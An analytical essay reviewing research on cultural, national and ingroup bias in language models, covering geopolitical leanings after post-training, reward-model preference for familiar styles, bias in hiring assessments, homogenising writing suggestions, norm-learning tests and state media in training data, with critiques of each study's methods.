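In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 to be people who prized individualism (in English, German and French) or collectivism (in Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The models then rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with 17 statements about independence or loyalty to the group, and the researchers compared these ratings with those the models gave without an assigned identity. Agreement with the assigned identity's values rose a little, while agreement with the opposing values fell about three times as much on average, and by almost five points for one statement.

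This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the instruction described someone who attached "extremely more importance" to one set of values, so rejecting the other set was close to following the instruction. A model that already agreed with the favoured statements may also have had little room to agree more. The models were rejecting values, which is different from mistreating the people who hold them.

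Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, brought people into the test. Four models read 6,050 short accounts of events that had made someone feel an emotion, such as a string of job rejections, and estimated how strongly the person felt it on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt gave the model one identity and the person in the account another, by race, nationality or religion. The researchers then computed

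empathy gap = (average estimate when the identities match − average when they differ) / standard deviation of the estimates.

Averaged over all prompts, the gap was 2.11 for the small Llama 3.1 model, 1.20 for Qwen 2, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.13 for the large Llama 3.1. For nationality, the small Llama's gap under the basic prompt was 2.40, or about 29 points on the 100-point scale. Instructions to stick strictly to the character raised this gap to as much as 3.78. The lowest estimates came when a "person from Palestine" judged the feelings of a "person from Israel".

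A model could produce that last result by correctly predicting how people in a war see their enemies. The danger is in using such a character for other tasks, such as sorting complaints or drafting replies to them. The large Llama showed almost no gap, which suggests that bigger models may be less prone to this, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

Later work separates the effect of a group's label from the effect of what a model has seen the group do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed models from OpenAI and Anthropic in small societies with two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold. Each model had to divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. When the model could keep none for itself, the label alone was worth about six points to the insider for the typical model that reacted to labels. When the model could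 keep points, the label was worth only about two.

Experience affected favouritism more than the label did. After the models had shared points for ten rounds, favouritism grew by roughly another 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the models extended it to strangers with their own group's label. When Chen gave the models fictitious histories in which their group had treated everyone equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. The models favoured the other side if their group had done so in the histories.

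The recent models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism in the ordinary runs, and Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra responded strongly to a fictitious history in which the groups had polarised. So telling a strong model that it belongs to a nation may have little effect, but showing it a long record of that nation's members favouring one another could influence it strongly. A culture's texts contain such a record. However, Chen put the record in the prompt, so the claim that training on it would have the same effect is an inference.

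A more pointed role can still make a model partisan. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models answer in French as a "Chinese patriot" and judge disputes between Britain and China. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Russian model GigaChat-Max took China's side every time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 84% of cases. The assigned loyalty mattered more than the developer's nationality.

### Do models side with their developers' countries?

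In those experiments, the experimenters gave the model a side. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether ordinary post-training also gives a model a side. They used seven pairs of models from seven developers in the United States, France and China. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the chat model the developer made from it.

The models judged short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, by mistake according to its government, and the other country shoots it down. Bladon and Bent inserted the names of 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country for each question, so their main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios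 where this usually happened. They also swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results, and ran the tests in English, French and Chinese.

They did not count the answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each country as its next word and computed

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country).

A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and a negative score means that the answer favouring the other country is more likely. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in English, a probability of about 46% for China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, a probability of roughly 95%.

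Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it, as one would expect from the developers' countries. The exception, Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly away from China. The table gives the chat models' scores in English, first when they had to answer immediately and then when they could explain themselves in a sentence or two.

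| Chat model | Developer's country | Immediate answer | After a short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral | France | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. It favoured China in disputes about sovereignty and in routine disputes about borders or trade, and did so more strongly when the other country was Japan or the United States than when it was Indonesia. Telling it to be neutral roughly halved this preference. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland.

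The evidence for the general claim about developers is weaker. With seven models, a split of six to one or better in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives a probability of 3%. The models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters. GLM's base version was already so unlike the others that it may have had some post-training before its release. "The developer's side" here means for or against China, which is a poor measure of whether a French model favours France. Mistral disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when asked in French (+0.45). These figures are also uncertain, because in English Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

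The right-hand column of the table weakens the claim further. After giving a short explanation, GLM leaned against China much more than Llama did. Qwen still gave China the higher probability on average, but its choices, counted across both orders of listing the countries, split almost evenly. A user who reads the explanation and the verdict might not notice any favouritism.

The language of the prompt had no consistent effect across models. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but they also moved the base models in that direction and lowered Qwen's score to +1.92.

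Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of post-training produced the shifts, or whether any developer intended them. A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Their result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that preference training reduces hostility to "them", because training can make a model politer about outsiders in general and also make it lean towards a particular country.

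Alibaba's models stand out again in *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote legal cases about war crimes, aggression and similar acts, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. Another model scored, from 0 to 15, how unevenly seven open-weight models treated the two versions. All seven treated them more unevenly when the cases involved countries in conflict or tension than when they involved fictional or uncontested ones. For Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models, cases involving China scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than the rest. No other model's difference exceeded 0.55, including that of MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese.

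Much of Qwen's uneven treatment came from calling a case factually wrong for one country but not for the other. The smaller of the two Qwen models did this in 22% of the contested pairs. Telling the models the user's nationality often changed their answers, but the net shift towards the user's country was small, and it was statistically clear in only one model.

### Tests that found no home advantage

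*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour some nationalities when deciding whom to help. The researchers sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests from people who wanted to gain power, take it from someone else, or both. None of the requests mentioned illegal means. The researchers assigned nationalities to the user and the other party, then swapped the nationalities and compared how often the models refused.

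When a request would only take power away from others, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the user was from China or one of its allies and the side losing power was from the United States or one of its allies than if the roles were reversed. However, models were somewhat more likely to help Americans gain power when nobody else would lose any. American and Chinese models showed both patterns, and the researchers did not detect a difference based on the developer's country. The effects are small, with refusal rates for the two sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. A comparison of twelve American and twelve Chinese models could have missed a modest home preference, but the American models were slightly more likely to help take power from Americans, which hardly suggests such a preference.

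*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) also reports that models do not favour their country of origin. An American, a Polish and a Chinese model answered one World Values Survey question, on the importance of God, as people of different ages, sexes and levels of education. The researchers compared the answers with those of real people in the United States, China and Slovakia (used in place of Poland, which was missing from the survey wave). The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched the Chinese respondents worst, with a distance of 0.436 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

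Testing how well a model knows a population doesn't show whether the model favours it. A model can give badly wrong estimates of how religious Chinese people are and still favour China in every border dispute. Another model may imitate Poles perfectly and still treat Poles and Germans alike.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict between Bladon and Bent's result and PowerBench's. Bladon and Bent forced models to say which of two governments was in the right, and measured the answers in log-odds, which can show even a slight preference. PowerBench had models act as assistants to a person, such as a Chinese logistics supervisor, and a slight preference seldom makes a model refuse to help. Developers also train their models heavily on when to refuse, perhaps in similar ways in both countries, but may give little thought to who is right about an airspace violation.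 An average over twelve Chinese models would also largely hide one partisan developer, and the other two experiments suggest that developers within China differ a lot.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested which source a model relies on when two conflict. They placed two contradictory statements, each in a different language, in a collection of news articles and asked 12 models for the fact in question. The models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the conflict. When one statement was in Russian, they tended to choose the other. Chinese and Western models had similar preferences, except that the Chinese models were slightly biased against English.

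The partiality in these results seems to depend more on how a particular developer trained its model than on the developer's nationality. The results provide little evidence about deliberate cultural alignment, because none of the experiments involved training a model on a nation's values and then having it judge foreigners. The experiment with partisan tweets came closest, and the effect there was large.

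### Could a model's partiality be justified?

Favouring one's own is sometimes acceptable. Most people think that a father may spend money on his daughter's education even if it would do more good elsewhere, and many think people may also favour their compatriots, though to a lesser degree. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that a man who can rescue only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife, has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose her. Samuel Scheffler argued more generally that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do more for the other person. David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), defended special obligations among members of a nation, who share a history and recognise one another as belonging together.

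Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion in 1988, starting from duties owed to everyone. He argued that humanity has divided up these duties, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor because patients would do worse if every doctor were equally responsible for all of them. Others argue from fairness that because citizens pay taxes and obey laws for one another's benefit, they owe one another something in return.

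The argument from relationships doesn't apply well to a model. A model has no wife or compatriots, and its tie to a nation comes from a company's choice of training data. People don't choose their nationality either, so one could object that the origin of the tie doesn't matter. A lawyer is also rightly partial to a client she met this morning, but that partiality comes with her job. A model that advises the daughter with the forgetful mother may likewise put that mother's care ahead of other old people's. It would show the same loyalty to a foreign user, so this gives it no reason to favour the daughter's nation.

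Goodin's argument is stronger. A public health service could reasonably commission a model to advise only its own patients on their entitlements. But this division of labour only determines whom the model serves. It doesn't determine how the model should assess people when it compares them. A doctor helping to decide which patient gets the only free operating theatre must not exaggerate her own patient's injuries. Goodin also held that people with no protector remain everyone's responsibility, which would include the many small communities that have no model of their own. Fairness to taxpayers would also cover a foreign carer who works in the country, since she pays its taxes too.

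People have to set their partiality aside when they act as judges. A magistrate should withdraw from her brother's case, even though there is nothing wrong with loving him. When a model tied to one group sorts job applications, it has the same conflict of interest with every applicant, and it can't be relied on to withdraw.

The problem gets worse when many employers use the same model. If each employer favours its own group, an applicant rejected by one may be favoured by another, but a shared model exposes her to the same prejudice everywhere she applies. Competing national models would not necessarily help her, because the employer chooses which one to use.

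A minority may have a better case than a majority for using a model that favours it. Hou and colleagues note that empathy for one's own group can help hold the group together, and that careless attempts to close the empathy gap could worsen existing imbalances of power. A small community might well want a model to argue its members' case to officials who ignore them. Those officials would know that the model was acting as an advocate. But an applicant whose form goes to a model with an undisclosed bias towards locals has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

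## How do unwritten norms in a model work against outsiders?

A model can put outsiders at a disadvantage without preferring any nationality if it judges people by rules that insiders have absorbed and outsiders have never heard. Suppose a model scores applications for a job looking after a family's forgetful mother. Local applicants all know to thank the family first and leave pay for a later conversation. A foreign carer opens with her hourly rate, because people where she grew up regard that as honest. If the model marks her down, it penalises her for breaking a rule that wasn't on the application form and has no bearing on how well she would do the job.

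### Rules that nobody states

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly" ones, such as dress codes. Following an important rule directly benefits other people. Following a silly rule makes nobody else materially better off, although the group may still punish anyone who breaks it. "Silly" refers only to the rule's material effect, and such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

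The main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. Much of this doesn't help them hunt. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, compared with the usual 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and puts bright feathers on them. The others mock him, and ethnographers report that he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

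Groups may keep such rules because they provide information. Someone who relies on her neighbours to stop thieves needs to know how many of them would really step in. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built, a member estimates the chance that a bystander will enforce a rule as

α / (α + β),

where α counts the enforcers she has seen and β the non-enforcers, each with a starting value for what she believed beforehand. Thefts are rare, so on their own they would teach her slowly. Dress codes and greetings give her many more chances to watch, at little risk. In simulations with groups of 100, those with many cheap silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm about enforcement, and they broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed. If enforcement was costly, though, the groups with the most silly rules failed early. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to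 learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

A group may therefore have good reason to keep its arbitrary rules. But these rules are hard on outsiders because a stranger can't work out a rule like the one about dark feathers for herself, as she could the rule against stealing.

Many norms are also hard to put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule in language the whole community shares, as with laws and proverbs. It calls a norm implicit if people can't state it that way but still agree on what breaks it. Japanese people sit farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans do, with Americans in between, but people in any one community would give different answers if asked for the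 correct distance. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict, as on a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone expects drivers to go 75.

Leibo and colleagues explain the difference between explicit and implicit norms with an analogy to language models. A person follows an explicit norm by recalling it, much as a model follows text in its prompt. An implicit norm is already part of the network that produces the behaviour. If the analogy holds, a model's implicit norms are harder to inspect than its explicit ones. A developer can read and delete a rule in a prompt, but a habit from training is spread over billions of numerical weights, and there may be no sentence that states it.

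People who break an unwritten norm are also seldom told which norm they broke. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that people mostly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove posts without explaining why. How harshly a society enforces its norms varies with what researchers call its cultural tightness. Outsiders can miss the signals altogether. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada and misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so they had to keep making the warnings stronger. Her hosts kept trying, but an applicant whom a model has marked down usually gets only a rejection, which doesn't explain what they did wrong.

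### From a habit to a score

A model can learn a community's unwritten norms without anyone involved disliking outsiders. Insiders write most of the text from which it learns what a good letter or a good answer looks like, and they often rate its answers too. A rater who finds an answer clear and polite may not notice that this judgment reflects local standards.

Training then turns familiarity into quality. Many developers use a reward model, a second model that learns from raters' choices to give any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that

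probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters choose the answer with local manners 60% of the time when two answers are equally good in substance. The reward model fits these choices best if local manners are worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Each answer gets only one score, so those points count as much as points for accuracy. An answer with foreign manners has to be 0.41 points better in substance to get the same score, and the score doesn't show how much of it came from manners.

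Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for this effect within one country. They used software to translate 1,843 examples from mainstream American English into African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and gave both versions to 17 reward models. All 17 predicted people's preferences less accurately in the translated version, by four percentage points on average, and gave the translated answers lower scores. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave away the PIN higher in African American Language.

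The results for human-written text were much less clear. Only six of the 17 models preferred the mainstream version, while nine significantly preferred the African American one. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had earlier rated output from part of the translation software as only moderately natural, so the models may have scored the translated text lower because it was clumsy. However, Mire and colleagues had to score the human-written texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models normally work. The experiment gives some support to the idea that reward models treat a familiar style as a sign of quality, but less than the translated examples suggest.

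When a model trained in this way scores the carer's application, it may simply rate her as a little less professional. To appeal, she would have to show that the employer misapplied some criterion, and she has no criterion to point to. The employer may not know of one either. (Under patronage, another unwritten rule of hiring, people at least tend to know that connections matter.)

Asking a model to explain its decisions may not make them fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The variants added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The résumés had no names, and the qualifications for each job stayed the same, yet the models favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for two or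 three sentences of explanation before the verdict did not reliably make the results fairer, and for some models and tasks it made them less fair.

This looks more like ethnic preference than an unwritten rule about manners, because the models could identify the candidates' ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed. But it still weakens the case for explanations, because an applicant who demands one may get a fluent paragraph that leaves out what influenced the decision.

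The wording of an employer's job posting can also affect how models rate candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models rated how strongly they recommended candidates, from 1 to 10. When the posting used culturally coded, exclusionary language instead of inclusive language, the average score for White candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16, and the scores of Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates fell further. But under the inclusive posting, White candidates scored at least 1.1 points below every other group. A model can evidently treat a posting's wording as a sign of who fits, and this doesn't always favour the majority.

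### Job interviews from India and Britain

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the whole process in *Invisible Filters*. They recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland answering general interview questions on video, transcribed the answers with software, and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical faults reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. Acting as recruiters, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

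Both models scored the Indian transcripts clearly lower than the UK ones for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK ones. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o's scores differed significantly.

Rao and colleagues then used regression to see whether style explained the difference. They held constant the variety of vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, and the frequency of hedging and assertive words. UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

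They also conclude that the models penalised long sentences, which could hurt speakers of formal Indian English. Their own figures don't support this. Each extra word per sentence lowered hireability by 0.014 points directly. But the readability measure they used falls by 1.015 for each extra word per sentence, and each point of readability lowered hireability by 0.016. The combined effect of one more word is therefore

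−0.014 + (−0.016 × −1.015) ≈ +0.002,

which is practically nothing. The same cancellation occurs for the other three qualities. The rest of the readability measure depends on syllables per word, so what the models seem to have rewarded was longer words.

A bigger difficulty is that the two groups differed in much more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and only 64 were students. People with more work experience have more to tell when asked about leadership or a difficult colleague, which may be why the gap was widest for storytelling. All the UK participants spoke English as their first language, while the Indian participants reported professional fluency. The transcription software also tends to make more mistakes with non-Western accents. A check of 30% of the transcripts found mostly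 misheard names, which the placeholders then covered, but subtler errors may have remained. The regression didn't control for any of these differences, so the 0.44 points could come from any of them.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each, with names that varied by gender, caste (upper or lower) and region (North or South India), and GPT-4o scored all 400. Caste and region had no significant effect on the scores. Gender had a small effect on two of the four qualities, but this effect disappeared in a stricter comparison.

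This is mildly reassuring about caste prejudice, and it fits the idea that a model can react more to how people speak than to who they are. But every name was Indian, so a test of whether GPT-4o prefers British candidates as such would need British names on the Indian transcripts.

The gap the study found is therefore consistent with unwritten norms, but the study doesn't show that they caused it. A better test would keep the substance of each answer and change only how it is expressed, or have recruiters from both countries rate the same interviews. If Indian recruiters ranked the Indian candidates as low as the models did, experience would be the more likely explanation.

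### Suggestions that change how people write

A model can also press its norms on people without judging them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers chose because it brings out values that people don't normally state. GPT-4o offered 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, and the others wrote without help.

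On average, suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' texts and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but the Indians gained less speed from each one they accepted. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian writers ignored these and wrote about what they wanted, but the suggestions still affected how they wrote. For example, a writer without suggestions described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while a writer with suggestions called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

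Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (1 would mean identical). They also trained a program to identify each writer's country, which was 90.6% accurate on unaided texts and 83.5% on aided ones. On emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 aided writers were Indian, always answering "Indian" would have scored 55%, so the suggestions had removed nearly all the differences the program could use to separate the two groups' emails.

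Corrected grammar doesn't explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Aided Indian texts also moved towards unaided American texts more than aided American texts moved towards unaided Indian ones, though both effects were small.

Some of the convergence is unrelated to America. Texts within each country also became more alike, and one of the model's most frequent suggestions for the email was the stock phrase "finds you well". If everyone's email opens with that phrase, it will be hard for a program to tell the writers apart, whatever their culture. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54, because they treat 2,784 pairs of unaided texts as separate observations when only 53 people wrote them.

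Still, an Indian applicant may encounter both a tool that scores her and a tool that helps her write. Rao and colleagues point out that she may then have to choose between adopting the preferred manner and accepting a lower score.

The experiments on interviews, résumés and writing all used general-purpose models that had a cultural default but that nobody had aligned with Britain, Singapore or the United States. If a developer trained a model only on ratings from one nation, insiders would have an even larger say in what counts as good, and the effect would probably be stronger, but none of these studies tested such a model.

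### Could a fluent model explain the rules to newcomers?

A supporter of cultural alignment can reply that a model with deep knowledge of a culture is what outsiders need. Locals often can't state their implicit norms, and may be too polite to explain them. With a model trained on thousands of complaints about rude applicants, the carer could learn to leave out her hourly rate before she sends the form.

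This is a good reply for norms that people have written about, although the help may be better for some countries than for others. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) used an existing collection of national norms to check whether three models broke them in open-ended conversation, either by giving bad advice about other people or by being rude themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke norms in 4% to 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 11% to 15% and Gemini 2 Flash in 16% to 23%. All three did better on Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than on China or South Korea. These models are now old, and other language models judged the conversations, with no human experts to check their judgments.

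Many norms are specific to one office or village and never appear in the training data. A model can explain such a norm only if it can infer the norm from people's behavior. Wynn and colleagues tested this ability in October 2026 with invented norms, such as including a certain symbol in every message or replacing "and" with "drendal". A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discussed exam questions with two GPT-5-nano agents that knew the norm. When the newcomer broke the norm, the agents replied only "No response."

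Remembering past discussions was not enough for the newcomer to follow the norm, even when a version of Claude Sonnet played that role. The test was a little harsh, since the newcomer's instructions didn't mention norms and told it only to find constructive ways to resume the discussion. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that analyzed earlier conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. The component ran on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. Gemma followed the norm about 69% of the time, and the other two about 35%.

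The most relevant result is that the models copied individual insiders' habits along with the norm, even though nobody enforced those habits. The models that followed the norm best also copied the most. In one case, a model correctly inferred that the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements. In another test, the habits were burdensome, such as opening with a sonnet when the limit was 200 words. Children copy less when copying is burdensome, but the models kept copying, and Gemma's accuracy and its rate of following the norm both fell by more than half.

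The prompt in one of the four designs partly explains this, because it asked the model to match the "communication patterns" in the transcripts, which could reasonably mean copying everything. But designs that asked explicitly for the rule and showed which messages had been refused reduced the problem without eliminating it.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gave stronger models a different test. The model is a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where it has to order or sit down and then leave. A hidden norm may forbid one of the doors or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks a norm gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps of learning, the model has to complete new tasks without breaking any norm. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so in the place where it had learned.

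| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm beforehand | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The human figure overstates how well people did relative to the models, because it counts the best of about four attempts at each norm, while the models' figures are averages. It is more informative to compare GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it is told the norm and when it isn't. The model can nearly always follow a rule it has been told, so most of its failures come from not working out the rule.

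The models learned mainly from their own mistakes, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that it must keep its distance from members of another group. It kept following this supposed rule while other agents broke it 173 times without punishment, and stopped only after its own next penalty. A model that learns this way would be a poor guide for the carer, who wants to know the rule before she breaks it.

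The two experiments partly disagree about copying. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms. It still succeeded every time on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. But the model was stronger than those Wynn and colleagues used, and a red cross is much easier to interpret than silence. It had also already mastered all eight norms, so the test can't show what happens when a model is still unsure of the rule. Real rejections are more like "No response." than a red cross, so the more pessimistic result from Wynn and colleagues is the better guide to offices and villages for now.

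Advising applicants also doesn't change how they are scored. If a model tells the carer not to mention pay first, she can comply, but the next applicant who hasn't asked for advice will lose the same points. An employer who learns of the rule, however, can print it on the form, or decide that it has nothing to do with looking after an old woman and stop scoring it.

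## How does the ideology of institutions get into a model?

Institutional ideology also works through unwritten rules, though these are more about power than manners. Because ministries, newspapers and firms follow these rules every day, nobody has to defend the beliefs behind them.

Suppose a newspaper reports the opening of a bridge. By custom, the reporter names the minister first, quotes his speech and gives the engineers a line at the end. The report leaves out the families who lost their homes to the approach road, because none of the paper's usual contacts speaks for them. A model trained to predict thousands of such reports learns to put the minister first, even though no reporter wrote that ministers deserve the credit for bridges. If a user asks who gave the city its bridge, the model will probably name the minister.

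Any body of text that developers collect to represent a culture will contain a lot of writing by institutions. Institutions publish more than most people do, repeat the same phrases and often make their text available for free, while people's complaints about a minister over dinner don't get published online. So a model trained on this text also learns norms about what to mention and what to leave out that suit the people who run the institutions.

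### State-coordinated news in training data

The most thorough evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. It reports six studies, five of them about China. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset taken from the web, for long runs of words that matched these articles.

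About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the average. Blocking official websites would remove little of this text, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site and the rest were copies elsewhere.

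Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested for memorisation. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave models the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The articles were very probably in the models' training data, though this doesn't show that they affected the models' answers about politics.

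Only one of the six studies changed what a model had learned. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each resulting model standard post-training in English, asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining.

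After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

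This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so the scripts explain only the extra effect of the scripted news. Every added document was scripted, whereas only about one in sixty is in CulturaX. The 80% figure is how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

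The next two studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language, and chose the one more favourable to China's government. When the question was about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. With another model as judge, the answer to the Chinese prompt was chosen 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites, produced the same pattern.

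The language of the prompt clearly caused these differences, since the questions were otherwise the same. The claim that state media explains this effect is an inference. People who write in Chinese may instead think better of China's government than people who write in English do, or may not voice their criticism.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much their people write online. The judges were also not fully independent, since GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus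 judged the Claude models. But the result held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish. On their project website, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study with newer models.

Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six results could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. Their explanation seems right about the direction of the effect. They expect the same effect from any institution that publishes a lot, in consistent wording, in a language with little other text. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in 59 countries, they found signs that public health agencies also influence models, which most parents would presumably want.

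Pretraining datasets are receiving less and less text from independent public broadcasters. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from web collections that developers use for pretraining. They counted every outlet that a government owns, funds or strongly influences, from the BBC to Russia's RT. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification of the outlets. The jump since 2024 seems to have come from independent outlets blocking web crawlers, while most controlled outlets did not.

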